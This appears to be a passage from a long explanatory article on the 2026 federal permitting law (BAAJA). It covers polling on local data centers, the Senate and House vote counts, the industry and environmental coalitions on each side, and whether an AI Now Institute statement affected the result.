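Few people said they knew much about data centers in a June poll, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), so their opinions could change. On 21 October, Trump wrote that companies that wanted their data centers to be popular should pay the community or its residents a "dividend".

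Heatmap tested that idea in an October survey by asking whether people would accept a one-time cash payment for having a data center built near them, and how much they would want. A majority said no amount would be enough. Among the rest, the median price was around $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because a number of people wrote in $999,999, the survey's maximum. These payments were hypothetical and therefore easy to refuse, but in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where the developer NorthPoint proposed real payments of $10,000 each, residents compared the offer to a bribe.

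### Did voters want a national pause?

All of those polls asked about a data center close to home. People commonly oppose a prison, a landfill or a wind farm nearby while accepting that the country needs them somewhere, and data centers may be similar. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found some evidence of this in July. A majority of voters didn't want a data center nearby, but they didn't want Congress to get involved either.

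That finding is awkward for the institute, which wants Congress to impose a national moratorium. It is almost as awkward for the bill's sponsors, because BAAJA also involved Congress in the issue.

The ballot measures can't show whether voters rejected the AI buildout, because they were local. Only two statewide measures on data centers had been introduced by August, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). A town's ban on data centers applies only within its borders, and some of its voters may be happy for the project to go to the next town.

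Support for wider pauses grew during 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved a one-year moratorium on new data center projects in the state, the first of its kind, and other states could follow, since 12 of the winning governors favor bans or moratoria. But when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium, most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea, according to PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. The new Congress may be friendlier to it. Still, the election results don't support the claim that voters rejected the AI buildout, since many wanted it to happen somewhere else or on stricter terms.

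### Did voters oppose the bill?

There is little sign that voters had BAAJA in mind. Officials had certified at least eight of the year's local measures by 11 August, seven weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, and none of the measures Bonatesta described concerned federal permitting. In Politico's October poll, 46 percent of Americans didn't know where their House candidate stood on data centers. Far more probably didn't know the candidate's position on a long permitting bill that was less than a month old.

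Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers in their messaging, Heatmap News reported, citing a transcript leaked to Punchbowl News. The Act does help the pipelines and power lines that serve some data centers, so the link isn't false. But the plan suggests that opponents saw public hostility to data centers as a way to defeat a much broader bill.

The bill's supporters also claimed these voters' support, because many winning Democrats had just campaigned on making data centers protect Americans from higher electricity bills. Crowley's plans for Wisconsin only partly support that argument. After the election, he told the Associated Press that he was considering rules to shield ratepayers from data centers' energy costs, make developers disclose more about their water and energy use, and ensure that a community supports a project before it proceeds.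 BAAJA partly covers ratepayer protection and disclosure, but it does not require a community's consent, which is what most of the local ballot measures were about.

A voter who disliked data centers could reasonably have supported or opposed the bill. Someone worried mainly about paying more for electricity might have welcomed the transmission rule, while someone worried about a gas plant nearby had good reason to oppose faster pipeline permits.

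### Should the new Congress have decided?

Opponents also argued that, whatever voters thought of the bill, Congress should not be taking it up in a lame-duck session just after they had elected a new majority. The campaign site No Dirty Data Center Deal urged readers, "Don't let them take your vote away!" Action Network's letter for supporters to send, *Stop the Lame-Duck Congress from Fast-Tracking Dirty Data Centers*, asked lawmakers to vote no and pledge to negotiate a new deal in the next Congress. Raskin and Karlsson complained that Democrats were rushing the bill through before newly elected members could "have a say".

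The strongest counterargument is that the Senate had been working on permitting since at least 2024, and the sponsors had published the bill's text five weeks before the election. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so waiting would have meant reintroducing it in January. The outgoing Congress also had the legal right to act. Congress has passed important laws in lame-duck sessions before, including the 2010 repeal of the ban on openly gay service members and the 2022 law protecting same-sex marriage.

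Most of the senators who voted on the bill would still have been in office in January to vote on its successor, because only about a third of Senate seats are up at each election. Trump would also still have been president and could have vetoed it.

Democrats might still have gotten better terms by waiting. With control of both chambers, they could have pressed for terms such as firm protection against the cost of power plants or stronger consultation with Tribes. But they might also have ended up with no law, while the administration remained free to keep blocking wind farms. People who agreed about data centers could therefore disagree about whether waiting was worth the risk, and did, depending on how urgently they wanted the power lines and the protection for wind and solar.

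Years of negotiation don't answer the whole complaint, however. The sponsors released their substitute four days after the election, with substantive changes that no voter could have considered. They had also planned from the start to hold the vote after the election, which spared members from defending a vote on the bill during a campaign in which almost every ad about data centers was hostile.

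## How did Congress decide, and did the statement matter?

Congress passed the bill with votes from nearly every Republican and a minority of Democrats. The AI Now Institute's statement probably made no difference to the result. The sponsors had finished the text before the institute published its objections, and the senators who explained why they had turned against the bill mostly cited Tribes, farmland, water and the lack of votes on amendments.

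### The Senate votes

The House had already passed H.R. 2347, the short tax bill on damages for sexual abuse, when the Senate sponsors chose it to carry S. 5653. Bureaucracy Times' *Seventy Senators Close Debate on a Permitting Bill Riding a Tax Bill* (2026) describes the arrangement in its title. Congress often does this to save time. After the Senate replaced the bill's contents, the House needed only one vote to accept the changes and send it to the president. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) still lists the bill under its old tax title and does not mention permits or power lines.

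Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so the bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party, and it got them easily.

| Date | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | End debate, first vote | 73 | 25 |
| 16 November | End debate on the sponsors' substitute | 70 | 27 |
| 18 November | Waive the Senate's deficit rule | 70 | 26 |
| 18 November | Adopt the substitute | 69 | 27 |
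| 18 November | End debate on the bill itself | 65 | 31 |
| 19 November | Pass the bill | 62 | 33 |

Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Waives Its Deficit Rule for the Permitting Bill* (2026) reported the vote to set aside the deficit rule, which discourages bills that cost more than they raise. The waiver is poor evidence of a bailout, since the tax exemption in H.R. 2347 would by itself cost the government some revenue.

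On the final vote, 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and the independent Angus King of Maine voted yes, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026). Thirty Democrats voted no, along with Bernie Sanders and two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. Five senators didn't vote.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was among the 14. In nine states with two Democratic senators, one voted yes and the other voted no. New Mexico was one of them. Its three House members also voted no, so Senator Heinrich was the only member of the state's delegation to support the bill, which he had helped write.

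Support fell with each attempt to end debate. Johansson (2026), in *Senate Permitting Bill*, cautioned against treating the procedural votes as endorsements, because a senator can think a bill deserves a vote and still oppose it. Six Democrats did that, voting to end debate on the substitute on 16 November and against the bill three days later: Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand, Andy Kim, Jon Ossoff, Jeanne Shaheen and Raphael Warnock. By then the bill needed only a simple majority. To stop it, opponents would have had to change the votes of six of the 65 senators who voted to end debate on 18 November.

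### Amendments that never got a vote

The substitute was the only major amendment the Senate adopted. Scheduling a series of amendment votes normally requires every senator's consent. Bommarito Consulting reported that on 19 November senators objected to both a proposed schedule and a late package of changes from the bill's managers. Oregon's senators, who wanted to keep data centers off public land, had also objected to a schedule of votes, so the bill's critics also contributed to the stalemate.

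Still, several critics lost their chance to change the bill. On 11 November, Hawley had announced four proposals to protect landowners, and he later complained that they were denied a vote. He said the bill favored data centers and industry at farmers' expense. His state, Missouri, had twice rejected the Grain Belt Express power line, and under the Act FERC can approve such a line despite a state's refusal. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada supported permitting reform and had helped write parts of the bill, but she voted no because the sponsors kept the historic preservation title, which she said undermined Tribal sovereignty and consultation.

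Senator Warnock of Georgia also supported the general idea but voted no. His reasons included concerns about safeguards for air and water, local input on data centers and the lack of amendment votes. He thought the next Congress could negotiate a better bill.

The late package that senators blocked may have included the exemption for communications facilities, which had appeared two days earlier. If so, the stalemate that defeated Hawley's proposals also kept a possible loophole for AI companies out of the Act.

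### The House vote and the signing

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, hoped to pass the bill after Thanksgiving, before Democrats took control in January, according to *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (Henderson, 2026). Earlier in the month, *Senate Advances Permitting Reform Bill In 73 To 25 Vote* (Henderson, 2026) had reported that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, opposed the bill as written. He and the Democratic leader in the Senate therefore took opposite sides.

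On 1 December the House first voted 213 to 210 for a "rule" setting the terms of debate. According to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a vote tracker from a public lands group that opposed the bill, only one Democrat, Jared Golden, voted for the rule and only one Republican, Victoria Spartz, voted against it. The narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support the bill had, because the minority party almost always opposes the majority's rules. The rule mattered because the House's faster procedure would have required two-thirds of the votes, and the bill got about 59 percent.

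The House then agreed to the Senate's text by 249 votes to 176. Brown (2026), in *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws*, counted 202 Republicans and 46 Democrats in favor and 11 Republicans and 165 Democrats against, which leaves one yes vote unexplained. The 46 Democrats included former party leaders James Clyburn and Steny Hoyer, according to Chastain (2026), in *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans*.

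If all 46 of those Democrats had voted no, the bill would have lost by 222 votes to 203. The SPEED Act had won only 11 Democratic votes a year earlier, so the Senate's version picked up about 35 more. The most likely reasons are the new power lines and the protection for wind and solar permits, which Democrats had asked for.

On the House floor, Bruce Westerman, the Arkansas Republican behind the SPEED Act, accused the bill's opponents of making money by dragging out the permitting process, saying, "They're concerned about their bottom line." That is an odd charge against the Tribes and state attorneys general who also objected, though it may be true of groups that sue over permits.

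Tribal sovereignty was central to the Democratic speeches that Brown reported. Dina Titus of Nevada objected to sidestepping consultation with the people who had lived on the land longest. Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico asked colleagues to look at the pueblo and Tribal leaders watching from the gallery. Teresa Leger Fernández, also of New Mexico, called the bill a "deal with the devil" and said it would give Trump too much power over which projects go ahead.

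The Act tries to limit that power with rules against singling out one kind of project. But Leger Fernández had a point about the timing, because Trump's agencies will be granting permits for the next two years, and the Project Certainty title will make many of those permits hard for a later president to revoke. Trump had endorsed the bill on 8 November, writing that it would "codify our America First Energy Agenda."

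Trump signed the Act on 3 December. Administration officials had praised it to reporters the day before, ABC News reported. Jarrod Agen, who directs the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, called it an early Christmas gift that would unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment stuck in the bureaucracy. Some of that investment would presumably have gone ahead anyway, and some projects may fail for reasons unrelated to permits.

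Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a data center developer would now have to supply its own power, put up capital in advance and make sure electricity prices nearby didn't rise. The Act guarantees less, because its firm requirement covers only transmission costs.

### Who was on each side

Gearino and Lavelle's *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (2026) reports that clean energy and fossil fuel advocates were on the same side, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* places unions and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental and Tribal groups on the other.

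| Group | Position | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, gas and mining companies | For | Faster approval of pipelines, drilling and mines |
| Wind and solar companies | For | New power lines, and permits that are hard to cancel |
| Large employers and unions | For | Getting more built, sooner |
| Some climate groups, such as Evergreen Action | For | New power lines, and data centers paying for grid upgrades |
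| Most environmental groups | Against | Weaker environmental reviews and fewer ways to sue |
| Tribes and Native organizations | Against | Less consultation about sacred places |
| Historic preservation groups | Against | Weaker reviews of harm to historic places |
| Critics of large technology companies | Against | More data centers |

Most of the industries that would build something under the Act supported it. An earlier letter asking Congress for permitting reform came from the Data Center Coalition, the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Council on Renewable Energy, and trade groups for mining, oil and liquefied natural gas. Johnson, who listed these groups in October, said most had embraced the bill and none had opposed it.

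The signers had three main demands: the SPEED Act's provisions, limits on states' power under section 401, and faster approval of power lines, with the customers who benefit paying for them. Johnson argued that the bill met all three exactly. The bill does match them well, which supports the claim that data center companies wanted a law like this one. But the third demand also produced the rule that makes data centers pay for grid upgrades, plus an extra charge.

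The Act divided renewable energy companies and environmentalists, who rarely oppose each other on a bill this large. Heather O'Neill, who leads the clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United, applauded it, saying uncertain and outdated rules had kept clean power off the grid. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, also applauded it. Abigail Dillen of Earthjustice Action said the Act would speed up projects "that should never be built," from data centers to immigration detention centers, according to Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*.

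Part of the disagreement was about what would happen if the bill failed. Blum reported that any version was less likely to pass under Democratic control in 2027. A wind developer waiting for a permit had reason to take the deal on offer, while a group trying to stop a pipeline could be happy with no deal.

The opponents didn't all want the same thing either. Treisman's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026) reports that environmental, preservation, public health and Tribal groups urged the House to improve the bill or kill it. America the Beautiful for All, a coalition that works to protect land and water, opposed the bill as written. Its *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Passed the Senate* (2026) reports that 88 organizations wrote to Congress on 16 November with shared concerns. The coalition's director mentioned AI data centers in a list that also included drilling,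 mining, land sales and detention centers.

### How data centers became the main line of attack

The bill's opponents had chosen to emphasize data centers well before the institute's statement. On the day the sponsors introduced the bill, groups were already planning to tie it to data centers in their messaging, according to the leaked call that Heatmap News described. Nine days later, Heatmap's *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026) said the bill had arrived when people campaigning over federal land and pipelines were already active.

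The letter from 185 groups followed on 13 October. Bill McKibben, a climate writer and activist, commented that it would be "highly ironic" if Congress made data centers easier to build right after an election largely defined by opposition to them. He made this argument three weeks before the results, and the local ballot measures then gave it some support.

The day after the election, Brown (2026) wrote in *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers, According to the AI Industry* that voters had rejected the idea that the data center rush was inevitable. The institute made much the same argument nine days later. Dillen instead told Blum that Americans had voted to check Trump's "lawlessness," an explanation that fits the national surveys of voters better.

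The campaign may have changed how supporters sold the bill. In January, Senator Whitehouse sought the industry's help, telling AI and data companies to "start showing up" for permitting reform. By December, he was presenting the bill as a punishment for the industry, calling it a "bipartisan whack against an industry run amok" in a statement quoted by ABC News. Public anger at data centers had grown considerably between the two statements, so the opponents' messaging can't fully explain the change.

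### Did a left-right alliance form against AI?

Three days after the statement, the Center for Data Innovation described two alliances that might shape AI policy in Congress. One would join progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who want to restrain large technology companies. The center cited the partnership between Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, in what they call a pro-human AI movement. This alliance might push for data center moratoriums, pauses in AI development, and limits on children's use of AI products.

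The other alliance would unite members of both parties who want faster AI development and adoption. The commentary favored this alliance, whose agenda included making data centers pay a fair share of electricity costs.

The BAAJA votes fit the second alliance better than the first. The bill passed with support from both parties and included rules for data center costs. Very few populist Republicans opposed it. Only two of the 49 Republican senators who voted were against it, as were 11 of the 213 House Republicans.

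Hawley is the clearest example of the left-right alliance. He sponsored the GRID Act with Blumenthal, and both later voted against BAAJA. But a vote on a permitting bill is a poor test of how Republicans feel about AI. A Republican who distrusts technology companies may still want more pipelines and fewer lawsuits, and a Democrat who likes AI may have voted no to protect Tribal consultation.

### Few traces of the statement

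The statement left little public trace. In Bommarito Consulting's summary, the reasons Hawley, Cortez Masto and Warnock gave for their votes did not mention the institute. The House speeches that Brown quoted didn't mention it either. A congressional office can read a statement without citing it, so this doesn't prove that nobody paid attention, and the timing is stronger evidence that nobody did.

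The text that became law was in the Congressional Record of 10 November, according to More Than Just Parks. The Senate adopted that text, blocked the late package of changes, and sent the bill to the House, which accepted it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) came out three days after the text appeared in the Record, so no provision in the Act can be a response to it.

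A few provisions could be responses to the institute's statement. The help for local governments judging data center proposals touches on its second claim, as do the added environmental and health reasons for acting against a project. But the sponsors released both provisions on 7 November, and may have been responding to people who criticized the September bill in October.

The institute didn't ask for amendments, which made it even less likely to influence the text. Other opponents did but got very little in the final two weeks. The attorneys general wanted revisions, Cortez Masto wanted a title removed from the bill, and Hawley had four proposals ready. A longer list of demands from the institute would probably have failed too.

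It's also hard to find a vote that the statement changed. Support for ending debate fell from 73 votes on 9 November to 70 on 16 November, and the statement appeared between the two. Hawley and Cortez Masto had switched sides by the second vote, but Hawley had announced the landowner proposals two days before the statement, and Cortez Masto had set a condition on 9 November for supporting the bill. Of the later switchers, Warnock came closest to the institute's position by asking for more local input on data centers. But a Democrat had just won the governorship in Warnock's state, Georgia, after a campaign with many arguments about data centers, so he had reason to raise the subject without the institute's prompting.

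The word "bailout" might seem a better sign of influence, because other opponents used it more after 13 November. On 16 November, Johnson (2026), in *Turn Off the BAAJA AI-Bailout Bulldozer*, told readers to lobby senators in person and attend a rally for a data center moratorium. Raskin and Karlsson's commentary came out on 17 November, and Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer made their case on 25 November.

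But the idea was already common among these groups. House progressives had come out against AI bailouts in October, as Common Dreams reported, and the 185 groups had called the bill a "back-door deal" a month before the institute called it a "backdoor bailout." The institute had been making a similar argument about AI companies since 2025, so it may have helped spread the idea, but this statement was a late addition.

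If the institute influenced the debate at all, it more likely did so through its data center toolkit than through its statement. People from three of the groups behind the October letter had helped with the toolkit, and they could have brought some of its arguments into the campaign long before the institute wrote to Congress, though the campaign still lost.

### What happens next

Federal agencies have until about 1 June 2027 to rewrite their NEPA procedures. Democrats will control the congressional committees by then. They can't easily stop a rule they dislike, but they can question the officials writing it and make the agency explain it in public.

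FERC also has to turn the Act's instructions on transmission into rules by the Act's deadlines. It normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, and then each utility files new rates for approval. FERC's last major rule on transmission planning took about two years, from April 2022 to May 2024, and utilities didn't have to file compliance plans until after that. The deadlines should speed this up, but households probably won't see any savings from data center payments in 2027.

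Lawsuits are likely once agencies start writing regulations and approving projects under the new law. Opponents will have a stronger case then, because courts generally want a concrete decision to review. A Tribe would have such a case if an agency left it out of a decision about a burial ground, though the Act limits what the Tribe could win.

Repeal looks very unlikely while Trump is president. He could veto it, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, and 62 senators have just voted for the Act. Smaller changes are more realistic, especially if Democrats attach them to spending bills that Trump needs. On the day of the House vote, the Center for Western Priorities called for urgent fixes in the next Congress.

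The first attempt to change the Act, S. 5848, would exempt some communications facilities from paying for grid upgrades. The House was due to vote on it on 8 December under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. If every member voted, 145 no votes would be enough to stop it. The 176 members who voted against BAAJA on 1 December could therefore defeat the exemption, even though they couldn't defeat the Act. But some of them may see the exemption as a harmless correction for telephone and cable companies, and no senator objected when the bill passed the Senate.
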